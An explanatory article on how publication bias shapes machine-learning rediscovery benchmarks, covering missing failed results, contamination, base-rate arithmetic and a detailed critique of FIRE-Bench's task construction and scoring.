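# Publication bias in machine-learning rediscovery benchmarks

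## How published successes become tests for AI researchers

A rediscovery task tests whether an AI agent can reach a published finding or method through its own research when that result is withheld. The agent is a language model that can write and run programs, read the output and decide what to try next, often for many hours. Its score depends on how much it recovers of the source paper, which is the paper that reported the finding or method. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call this the "oracle paper". They take a research question and an experimental setup from a recent conference paper, withhold the findings, switch off web access, and count how many of roughly ten sub-discoveries appear, with evidence, in the agents' final report.

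Benchmark builders want a known answer because open research is very hard to mark. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that when nobody has yet answered a question, a grader has nothing to compare a submission with, and AI reviewers are too unreliable to judge it on their own. Du and Chung had this problem with two further questions for which they had no oracle paper, so they had to screen the agents' findings by hand, compare them with related work and validate the promising ones. On the rediscovery tasks, a language model did the marking, and a blinded expert assessment agreed closely with it.

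Benchmarks that take their known answers from papers are subject to publication bias, the tendency of successful results to be published more often than failed ones. Their tasks come mostly from successes, so an agent taking the test works mostly on questions that have already led to a successful result.

### From ten attempts to one task

In a hypothetical case, ten laboratories want a small language model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes without making the model larger, and each tries a different change to the training. One adds random noise to the practice problems, another mixes in ordinary prose, and a third trains two copies of the model and averages them. Laboratory seven repeats the hardest tenth of the problems in the last hour of training, and its model's error rate falls from 20% to 14%. The other nine laboratories see no improvement.

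Suppose ten laboratories each test a different method, and only the one that reports a success publishes. Readers of its paper cannot tell whether that success took one attempt, ten or a hundred. Robert Rosenthal's *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979) describes the extreme case, in which every published study is a false positive and the null results, 95% of all studies, remain unpublished. If all ten methods were useless and each laboratory accepted a 5% risk of mistaking luck for an effect, the chance that at least one would have a "success" to publish would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A benchmark that used such a paper as its answer key would penalize AI agents for correctly finding that the method doesn't work.

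Psychology gives a rough idea of how strongly publication can favor positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology papers had positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Some of that gap may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for their riskier hypotheses, so it is not a clean measure of how many negative results go unpublished.

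Laboratory seven's paper also leaves out the three rules its researchers tried for picking out the "hardest" problems before they found one that worked. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that researchers leave such failed attempts out of the record even when the project ends in a publishable result. A benchmark can include them if its builders start from something other than the finished paper. Every task in *ARE-bench* (2026) begins in the middle of a real researcher's working session, with the unfinished files and failed attempts still in place, and the agent has to take the next step. The benchmark therefore depends on which researchers and projects happened to leave usable sessions behind.

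A second filter applies when a benchmark builder turns a published paper into a task. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed 5,878 candidate papers to 100 tasks. They dropped papers whose experiments need a wet laboratory, whose data are not public, or whose method amounts to a single lookup. For each remaining paper, they show the agent what the field already knew and what remained puzzling, but hide the claims and conclusion. They also criticize many other benchmarks for accepting only questions with a computable target, a requirement that "silently selects which science gets asked".

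For laboratory seven's paper, the builder gives the agent the small model, the practice problems and a day of computer time, and asks how repeating some problems late in training affects arithmetic errors. The hidden answer is that repeating the hardest tenth of the problems reduces errors. Laboratory seven had to choose this question from at least ten without knowing whether it would lead to a useful result, but the agent doesn't have to make that choice.

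### What an agent can infer from the task

The benchmark's builder has hidden the finding, but an agent that recognises the format can still infer that the question is worth asking and can be answered with the resources supplied.

An agent given a question already known to be worth asking does not have to choose the problem itself. Bisht and colleagues treat problem selection as a different skill from problem solving, one that weighs theoretical significance against tractability, cost and what a field needs. An agent that would spend a year on trivial questions if left to itself could still get full marks on laboratory seven's task.

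It makes sense to keep experimenting for longer when you know that an answer exists. Suppose that one method in ten works, and that a competent experiment shows an effect half the time if the method works and never if it doesn't. A laboratory starts with a 10% chance that its method works. After one experiment that shows no effect, the chance is about 5%, and after three it is about 1.4%, when most laboratories would sensibly stop. An agent that knows its question comes from a successful paper can stay certain that the method works however many experiments show no effect, so it should carry on.

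OpenAI has supplied this kind of information on purpose. In July 2026 its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains instructions to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists and not to answer that the problem is open. Mathematicians often find that, without such instructions, a model cites earlier failures instead of attempting the problem, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. It is unknown how much the assumption helped, because OpenAI also offered up to 64 parallel agents and required at least eight hours of effort in the same prompt, and it published no run without the assumption for comparison. OpenAI was also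 guessing that a proof existed, whereas the builder of a rediscovery task already knows the answer.

People also respond to news that something is possible. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points, the mathematician Thomas Bloom and several colleagues used similar techniques to settle another old problem, which Bloom had already thought about a lot. Bloom remarked that once something looks possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder" (*Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Smithsonian magazine).

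An agent can also learn from the resources it is given. When laboratory four saw no improvement, its researchers could not tell whether the method was useless or their model was too small to show the effect. An agent on a rediscovery task can rule out the second explanation because benchmark builders check for it. For example, *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of findings from machine-learning conferences, includes only papers whose core experiments run within 24 hours on modest hardware.

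Even if an agent drew none of these inferences, its score would still reflect the selection. Every question in the benchmark has an answer, so the average excludes cases where good work would have produced no positive result. Disguising the tasks so that the agent could not guess their source would remove the hints but leave the average just as skewed. Including questions known to yield no positive result would help with both problems.

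### Selection and contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain a task's answer, so that the model can recall the answer instead of discovering it. Benchmark builders worry about this a great deal, and they usually guard against it by choosing source papers newer than the training data. If laboratory seven publishes in November and the model's training data end in June, the model cannot have memorised the finding. However, whatever the paper's date, the benchmark still omits the nine failed methods and includes the question only because laboratory seven succeeded.

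Contamination can also occur without selection for success. If laboratory four described its failure in a blog post and a model trained on the post, a task built from that failure would be contaminated.

Research on forecasting offers the clearest evidence that selection alone can leak information. To test a language model's forecasts quickly, researchers often ask about events that happened after the model's knowledge ends but before the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question written in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A model that knows nothing after 2021 can still answer it if it knows that the test takes place in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 is "no". Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least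 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for similar reasons.

Questions that researchers write after the event are more like rediscovery tasks, because the writer works from a record of what happened. News reports cover things that happened more than things that unsurprisingly did not. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers scored over 80% on one set of yes-or-no questions made from news articles. Rediscovery tasks leak less of the answer, because an agent that infers that laboratory seven found something still has to work out which problems to repeat and whether errors went up or down.

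Checking that a result was published after a model's stated training cutoff does not reliably rule out contamination, because the developer offers that date as a guide for users and does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in the middle of that month, though they say it may have guessed. They regard the model's release date as the safe limit, provided that nobody later adds newer facts to its system prompt.

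### Base rate, recovery rate and yield

One task is too few to calculate a percentage, so suppose there are a hundred research problems like the arithmetic one. For each problem, ten laboratories try different routes, one succeeds and publishes a paper, and that paper becomes a rediscovery task. An agent recovers the finding in 60 of the hundred tasks. The same agent then tries the 900 failed routes, without being told that they failed, and reports success on 180 of them.

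| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A question or method that a researcher could choose to pursue | Repeating hard problems; adding noise |
| Productive direction | A direction that yields a real finding or improvement if someone pursues it competently | Laboratory seven's method |
| Dead end | A direction that yields no such result, however competently anyone pursues it | The methods of the other nine laboratories |
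| Base rate (π) | The share of productive directions among all those a researcher would try | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Recovery rate (s) | The share of productive directions on which the agent reaches the finding | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| False claim rate (f) | The share of dead ends on which the agent nevertheless reports a success | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| Yield | The share of all attempted directions that end in a true finding, equal to π times s | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |

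A rediscovery benchmark estimates only one quantity in the lower half of the table, the recovery rate. The agent here would score 60%, although it turns only 6% of directions into true findings and produces three false reports for every true one. The score cannot reflect the false claim rate, because the benchmark contains no dead ends. Even the 60% may overestimate s, since the agent had the hints that come with a task.

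The base rate is hard to determine even for someone who can see every attempt. Laboratory four may have failed because of a programming error. If so, its method was a productive direction, and the true share for the arithmetic problem is two in ten. Because of such errors, counting successes among attempts tends to give too low a base rate, unless false positives offset them. The base rate also depends on who chooses the directions, so an agent with better or worse judgment than the ten laboratories would face a different mixture.

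Mathematicians have begun to choose test problems before anyone knows the results. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that famous AI proofs give an incomplete picture of what the models can do. They randomly picked 200 recent papers containing an open conjecture, took one conjecture from each, and had GPT models attempt them all. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these held up when another instance of the model checked them. The other 75 conjectures remain in the total used to calculate the success rate. This removes only part of the selection, because someone thought each conjecture was worth publishing, but there is no guarantee that anyone can settle them today.

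Machine learning's rediscovery benchmarks have no such sample, which leaves two questions. The first is how much selection inflates measured success, both by leaving out dead ends and by giving hints. The second is how to adjust a score for the base rate. This takes only a simple multiplication once π is known, but most of the evidence for its value is held by laboratories that never published.

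## How many failures are missing from the machine-learning literature

Nobody has counted machine learning's unpublished failures directly. Researchers can count the published successes and failures, check how many of the successes hold up, and infer how many failures are missing. One detailed attempt, published in 2024, covers the use of neural networks to simulate fluids.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

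Engineers predict how air flows over a wing by solving partial differential equations, which relate a quantity such as velocity to its rates of change in space and time. Standard numerical methods approximate the solution on a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but slower. A neural network trained on earlier solutions might produce an answer faster.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy such as grid size, with a standard numerical method's. They excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists already knew was far slower than standard methods on these problems. Of the 82 qualifying articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported doing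 worse, and 2 had similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. Under their rules, a fair comparison matches the two methods on accuracy or running time and uses a numerical method that is efficient for the equation. Many articles timed their network against the same solver that had generated its training data. That solver ran at high accuracy and could have run much faster at the network's lower accuracy. Of the 76 comparisons, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful, and 14 passed.

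A network that beat a weak baseline might still beat a strong one. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the 60 comparisons that used weak baselines, this time with stronger ones, and the standard method won seven. In one of the other three, from the most cited article in the review, a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. If 70% of all 60 comparisons reversed, machine learning would come out ahead in 34 of the 82 articles, or about 41%, instead of 93%. This estimate is rough because the ten came mostly from highly cited articles on simple geometries and were not a random sample.

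Failures can go missing because researchers never publish them, or because they publish them in a form that makes them look like successes, which McGreivy and Hakim call outcome reporting bias. Only failures published in this form can become rediscovery tasks.

McGreivy and Hakim found signs of disguised failures by reading the articles closely. Some articles gave running times for certain equations but not others, and some used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text. McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 claimed successes with 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their solvers were slower than standard ones. Of the claimed successes, 80% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 8% of the physics-informed articles. Only 12% of the physics-informed articles mentioned it anywhere.

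That contrast probably overstates how much authors conceal. The 76 articles had to compare speeds to be included, whereas the 60 only had to report accuracy. Authors may also see no need to mention that a technique is slow when everyone in the field knows it.

The evidence for unpublished failures is less direct. McGreivy and Hakim infer them from the imbalance between 76 claimed wins and 4 losses, and from methods that succeeded in their original article but did worse when other researchers changed the equation or its parameters. In a broader sample of 232 abstracts that described results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of underreporting but no proof, and they do not estimate how many projects researchers abandoned without publishing.

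### Counts from other subfields

The papers in the fluid review are now more than three years old. In newer counts from other parts of machine learning, many claims of success also look doubtful on closer inspection.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat existing ones. Among papers on image classification, the median improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so luck could easily explain the difference. For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was really no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. It was lower for papers on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours),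 but still exceeded 5% in 53% of them. Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume how often competing methods get the same images right, because papers seldom report this, but their conclusions held across a range of assumptions.

Weak baselines are still common. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds simple models to compare with published deep-learning methods. On 12 of 36 tasks, the simple model did at least as well as the published method. Authors can also make a method look better by leaving stronger competitors out of their tables. According to *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), only 4 of 21 papers on recognising emotions with the DEAP dataset acknowledged published results that were more accurate than their own.

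*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods derived from SMOTE, a 2002 technique for helping a classifier recognise a rare category by creating artificial examples of it. In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong classifier and tune its threshold for assigning an example to the rare category. Intharah and colleagues chose mostly high-impact papers, so an obscure paper about a failed variant had little chance of inclusion.

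Selective publication can make a literature misleading even if every researcher reports results honestly. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical case from quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers, or simulations of them, to learn from data. In this case, conventional models score 0.65 on average and quantum models 0.55, with some variation around each. A hundred researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, without searching for the best conventional model in the same way. The published quantum models average 0.74, so quantum models look better although they are worse on average. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which results selected for being good tend to overstate the true effect. If a rediscovery benchmark scores an agent against a published margin, the agent may have to match a lucky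 result.

The real quantum literature also looked more favourable to quantum models than a direct test did. Bowles and colleagues found 55 relevant papers up to the end of 2023. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a conventional one, and only three found that it did not. They searched for papers containing the word "outperform", which might favour successes, although other search terms gave similar patterns. When they tested 12 quantum models on small simulated problems, conventional models did better overall.

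### A comparison group from psychology

None of these counts includes a comparison group of studies guaranteed publication whatever they found. Psychology has such a group in Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The figures given earlier, 44% positive results in these reports against 96% in standard papers, come from Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021). They compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard papers, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*.

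If both groups tested equally promising hypotheses, the 52-percentage-point gap would reflect failures that stayed unpublished and failures that authors turned into apparent successes. However, Registered Reports may attract riskier hypotheses, because guaranteed publication matters more to a researcher who expects a negative result. Researchers may also use the format to replicate studies they doubt. *Registered Reports*, an article in favour of the format, presents it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for replications and negative results.

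O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to build a database that pairs Registered Reports with closely matched standard papers. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it is hard to match papers on how confident their authors were beforehand. A publication ratio is how many times more likely a successful attempt is to be published than a failed one, and calculating it from the two percentages runs into the same difficulty.

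### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a single measure of how far a literature exaggerates success. The "null result gap", written Δ, is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate:

Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed about 36% of them, so the gap between presented and confirmed success is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also gives rough values of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, again based on replication projects, but none for machine learning. The same subtraction for the fluid articles, using the rough estimate that 41% would survive a fair comparison, gives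 a gap of about 0.5.

Both shares in the formula for the null result gap describe published hypotheses only, so the gap does not measure how many null results are missing, despite its name. In the example of the ten laboratories, the only published result was real, so the gap is zero although nine of the ten attempts are missing. The measure is more useful for estimating how many source papers make false claims, and so how many rediscovery tasks might have a wrong answer key. It cannot supply the base rate, which also depends on the unpublished attempts.

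Chauhan also argues that AI systems could amplify the exaggeration when they search the literature, generate hypotheses from it and evaluate the results. Chauhan multiplies three factors, 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for generating and 1.2 for evaluating, to get about 2.18. These factors were chosen with related biases in mind, not measured in a working AI scientist. If each were 1.1, the product would be 1.33. Because Chauhan set every factor above 1, the calculation assumes amplification and can't show whether it occurs. Chauhan describes the factors as first-order estimates and calls for direct measurement.

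### What missing failures do to a predictor

Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) measured how a chemistry model's predictions worsen when its training data contain too few failures. The model was meant to predict a reaction's yield, which is the amount of product it makes as a share of the theoretical maximum. Chemists often don't publish low-yielding reactions, according to Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments*, so the published record contains too many high yields.

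Bisht and colleagues report that Strieth-Kalthoff's team trained models to predict yields for four types of reaction, using between 37,000 and 190,000 published examples of each. For every type, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was below 0.5, and the average error was at least 15%. Models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically had errors of roughly 5%.

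To find out why, the team reproduced biases from the literature in its training data. Imposing the published mix of many successes and few failures cut the correlation from 0.78 to 0.49, and the correlation fell further when the training set was smaller. Chemists also tend to use the same few reagents, and reproducing that habit in the data raised the prediction error by about 30%. Adding only a few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially.

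The experiment shows that leaving out failures can make a model trained on the remaining data much less accurate. A language model that has read mostly successful papers might misjudge research ideas for the same reason, but a yield predictor is too different from a research agent for the figures to apply to both. An agent can also run an experiment and find out that its guess was wrong.

When Strieth-Kalthoff's team left failures out of the training data, the predictor's correlation dropped from 0.78 to 0.49. That drop does not show how much a rediscovery score is inflated, because a rediscovery benchmark leaves failures out of the problems it tests an agent on, which can make the agent look better.

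Even systematic experiments record failed reactions imperfectly. They often use tiny volumes of liquid, and *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* points out that small dispensing errors can change the measured yield. No archive could contain some other failures, because nobody ran the experiments. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that chemists favour familiar conditions because they are likely to work.

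### The case for publishing failures

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call on machine-learning conferences to publish more papers about methods that fail to beat existing ones. When these results go unpublished, other groups may spend time and computing power on an idea that has already failed. Publication also lets other researchers work out what went wrong. They cite a 1994 paper on why recurrent neural networks, which process data in sequence, were hard to train. Three years later, other researchers introduced a new kind of network designed to overcome that problem. However, the 1994 paper was about a weakness in an established method, and Karl and colleagues acknowledge that such papers are easier to publish than papers about new ideas that failed.

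*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that leaving failures unpublished was once reasonable, because finding a record of a failed attempt could take more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search such records quickly. Publishing failures could also help policymakers. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that without negative results, governments get an incomplete picture of what AI can do.

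Failure records could improve models, but the evidence from chemistry is mixed. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato and colleagues (2025) started with a model that correctly predicted 52.9% of reactions in one family. Bisht and colleagues report that training on 22 successful reactions and 748 artificially generated negative examples raised this to 58.6%, compared with 54.9% for conventional training on the 22 successes alone. With 220 successful reactions, conventional training on successes worked better, so the negative examples were most useful when successes were scarce.

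One objection to publishing failures is that many reveal little about the idea being tested. Researchers may have tuned the method badly, tested it on the wrong problem or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can be just as unreliable, since a small improvement may come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets. They argue that reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases.

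They are right about the need for care, but a failure takes more work to establish than a success, because one sound experiment can show that a method works in at least one setting, while a failed experiment, however careful, rules out only the settings tried. To show that its method was not worth pursuing, laboratory four would have to test a range of settings and larger models, and confirm that its code could reproduce known results. Karl and colleagues therefore consider open, usable code even more important for negative results than for positive ones.

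Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, also warn that a badly implemented method may prove influential once someone implements it properly. They propose that reviewers approve a paper's hypothesis and experimental design before the authors run the experiments, and that the paper then be published whatever the result. Reviewers could require at that stage enough tuning to make a failure informative. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that there may be too few good reviewers to do this for every paper. Karl and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which authors first submit the idea and experimental setup, and reviewers see the results only in a later round.

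*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests sorting failures by whether the method was flawed, a sound experiment found no effect, or nobody can tell which. A benchmark builder looking for genuine dead ends would need failures from sound experiments. If the builder used a failure caused by a programming error, an agent that avoided the error could lose marks for correctly reporting that the technique works.

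## FIRE-Bench: recovering findings from conference papers

FIRE-Bench tests whether an agent can recover the main finding of a published study from little more than the study's question. Wang and colleagues built its 30 core tasks from papers about how language models behave. They discarded some kinds of research at each stage, usually for good practical reasons. One kind they discarded was research without a clear result.

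### From conference proceedings to thirty tasks

Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, for terms such as "LLM" and "language model". They treat acceptance at these conferences as a sign of impact and a reason to trust the results. The search can't find studies that researchers abandoned or that reviewers thought uninteresting. Of the final 30 papers, two come from journals and three are preprints, but these are also finished papers that report findings.

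A language model then filtered the search results, keeping papers whose main contribution was an experiment on language models' behaviour. It dropped purely theoretical papers and those that introduced a new architecture, training algorithm or benchmark. About 50 papers remained. This step favours questions that a researcher can answer by testing an existing model. It would have excluded the work of all ten laboratories in the arithmetic example, including the successful one, because they were trying to improve a model.

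Two FIRE-Bench authors read the remaining candidates and kept 30 that met three criteria. The data and models had to be public, the core experiments had to run within a day on modest hardware, and the paper had to report specific, non-trivial findings backed by a figure or table. The first two criteria make a task feasible, while the third selects directly for successful results, since a paper with an ambiguous result would fail it.

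Next, GPT-5 Pro turned each paper into a tree of research questions. The root is the paper's broadest question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is a single experiment with its dataset, method and measure. The trees are faithful to the papers, and human annotators who checked five of them gave average marks of at least 4.8 out of 5 on every criterion. The instructions require every leaf to correspond to a figure, table or named section of results, so the trees omit any experiment that the researchers ran but left out of the paper.

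To write the task, Wang and colleagues pick a leaf that corresponds to a main figure or table and give the agent the question one level above it. The agent then has to design the experiment, which the leaf would have specified in full. The agent also gets the datasets and the measure of success. For a task on whether models can correct their own reasoning, it gets three sets of test questions and two models, and it can call each model up to 300 times. The original researchers used the same three sets, so the agent doesn't have to find a setting in which the published result appears.

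For scoring, GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's account of its result into individual claims, then checks which of them match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports. Recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a paper makes four claims and an agent makes five, three of which each match a different claim in the paper. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on FIRE-Bench's 100-point scale. Because the score measures agreement with the paper, a true claim missing from the paper lowers precision as much as a false one.

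Wang and colleagues compared the automatic splitting of claims with a human's and found close agreement, with an F1 of 0.89. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that this check covers only the splitting step of the matching procedure.

### What the question gives away

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave language models a question and a set of documents, then varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

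The agent receives the question, "How does model accuracy depend on the position of relevant information in the context?" This wording presupposes that position affects accuracy. Before the study, position might have made no difference, and researchers who found no effect might have had nothing to publish. The agent can rule out that result before it runs any experiments. The question also identifies position, out of the many features of a prompt, as the one to vary, so the agent only has to find how accuracy changes with it.

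The tree on Wang and colleagues' website has a more neutral root question for this paper, which is whether models use information well anywhere in a long context or whether its position matters. An agent given that question would have to consider both answers, and the grader could use the same answer key.

The published curve can also make a cautious conclusion look like a mistake. In one run, an agent tried 20 positions with 200 questions at each. Accuracy was 53% for the first five positions, 43% for five in the middle and 45% for the last five. The agent called the rise at the end a "mild rebound", though it was small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that concluded that accuracy was best at the start and dropped later. They classed this as an error of analysis because the agent had missed a slight recovery at the end. If its data looked like those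 from the first run, its conclusion was defensible.

Six of the 30 questions in the paper's appendix assume that an effect exists. The most revealing is about in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. It asks how repeated patterns in the examples influence this ability, "including both its beneficial functions and detrimental effects". The published finding is that repetition strongly influences in-context learning and can create both helpful and misleading associations, so the question contains most of the answer. Of the other 24, 18 begin as yes-or-no questions and 6 ask how well or to what extent models do something.

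All four agents that Wang and colleagues tested had higher average scores on those six tasks than on the rest. The best agent averaged 53 on the six and 45 on the other 24, and the runner-up averaged 54 and 39. Six tasks are too few to show that the wording raised the scores, especially since these tasks may be slightly easier in other ways.

A better test would make agents answer without running any experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of this kind on DiscoveryBench, where models propose hypotheses about a dataset. Llama-3 scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 when it could analyse them with code. It could therefore get almost all of its low score from the question and a description of the data alone. The same test on FIRE-Bench would show how much of an agent's score comes from research rather than from the prompt and what the model already knows.

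### Two kinds of positive result

The project's website gives the published finding for 22 of the 30 tasks. The table sorts those 22 by how each finding answers the question on the website.

| Answer | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, the effect or ability exists | 13 | Effect of position in the context; racial bias in medical predictions; recognising a test; reasoning without being prompted to; errors that snowball; order of premises; bias from assigned personas; position of multiple-choice options; prompt formatting; internal maps of space and time; repetition in examples; overestimating people's rationality; harmless rewording that triggers false answers |
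| No, it does not | 6 | Correcting one's own reasoning; admitting the use of hints; explanations that help people predict a model; accurate statements of confidence; learning general procedures from worked examples; dividing resources as people would |
| Mixed | 3 | When step-by-step reasoning helps; matching the fractal structure of human text; asking for missing information |

Affirmative findings outnumber negative ones by about two to one, but the ratio depends heavily on how the questions are worded. One question on the website is whether models favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests, and the answer is yes. Another is whether models are robust to changes in those positions, and the same finding makes that answer no.

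"Positive result" can mean that an effect exists, or that a study established something worth publishing. Publication bias concerns the second sense, and all 22 findings are positive in that sense, including one paper's finding that models cannot correct their own reasoning. None of them is an inconclusive result or the failure of an idea nobody else had considered. The self-correction paper comes closest to a null result, but it had an obvious audience because earlier work had reported gains from self-correction.

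The selection also makes the findings easier to guess. Fifteen of the 22 describe a fault in language models, such as bias, overconfidence or sensitivity to irrelevant details. An agent that always guessed that the model had a fault would start in the right direction on about two-thirds of these tasks, though it would still need to get the details right to match the paper's claims.

### Scores and the contamination check

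Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the best score on FIRE-Bench, an F1 of 46.7 with the model Sonnet 4. OpenAI's Codex scored 41.9 with GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the older o4-mini. On ten further tasks about computer vision and neural networks, Codex and OpenHands with each of its two models averaged between 13 and 30.

Wang and colleagues ran most of these tests in August 2025, and their leaderboard lists only the same four agents. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Du and Chung used a different scoring method and report higher recovery on other papers.

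Claude Code's F1 of 46.7 is not the percentage of tasks it solved. Its average recall, 48.3%, is a closer measure of the recovery rate s, but recall gives partial credit for recovering some of a paper's claims. Performance also varied widely between runs. On the task about whether models can recognise a test, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

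Agents might have remembered some of these papers from training. To check, Wang and colleagues compared agents' results on tasks from papers published before and after each model's stated knowledge cutoff (June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5). They compared easy, medium and hard tasks separately so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for memory.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for papers from before the cutoff. With GPT-5, OpenHands scored 22.6 on hard tasks from before the cutoff and 31.0 on those from after it, but on medium tasks its score fell from 44.5 to 23.1. Each average covers between one and eight tasks. They conclude only that there is no strong sign of contamination. They also found no agent that had looked up its source paper on the web, although they had not blocked access to it.

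This comparison cannot show the effect of selection, because the papers on both sides of the cutoff passed through the same filters. If using only questions with a publishable answer adds ten points to every score, both averages rise by ten and their difference stays the same.

### When an agent disagrees with the paper

An agent may lose marks for a true finding that the source paper does not contain. To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four types. Depending on the agent, between 4.5% and 10.9% were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Between 42% and 71% contradicted it, and the rest were irrelevant or too general. For Claude Code, about 48% of claims were unmatched, so plausible alternatives made up roughly 5% of all its claims.

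These figures are good evidence that the scoring did not miss many unexpected discoveries by the agents. They are weaker evidence that the agents were wrong whenever they contradicted a paper. A language model proposed the labels and the authors reviewed them, but the model's instructions described the published finding as "the correct conclusion found by human researchers". The procedure did not include repeating the experiments, so a correct rejection of a false finding would also count as a contradiction.

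In one task, agents test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The source paper found that it does. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three runs, and the best averaged 34.2. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents added racial labels to patients' notes without first removing the racial cues already there.

Wang and colleagues give an example of an error on this task, which they attribute to the agent's failure to remove racial cues from the patient notes. However, an agent's report in the paper's appendix reaches a very similar conclusion and describes removing those cues. That agent made five versions of the notes for each of 100 patients, identical except for the racial label, and found no significant differences in cost or length of stay. Only 182 of the 500 responses were usable, so the agent may have missed a real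 bias, but it did use the kind of control that Wang and colleagues say was missing.

The source paper for the self-correction task found that models do not reliably improve when asked to review their own reasoning. When an agent tested GPT-4o on 30 maths problems, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 97% after two rounds of review. This contradicts the published finding, but the effect may depend on the model, and the paper did not test GPT-4o. The agent's result could also be a mistake. GPT-4o's initial 63% is suspiciously low, since the older GPT-3.5 scored 83% on its first attempt, and the review may only have corrected the format of GPT-4o's answers.

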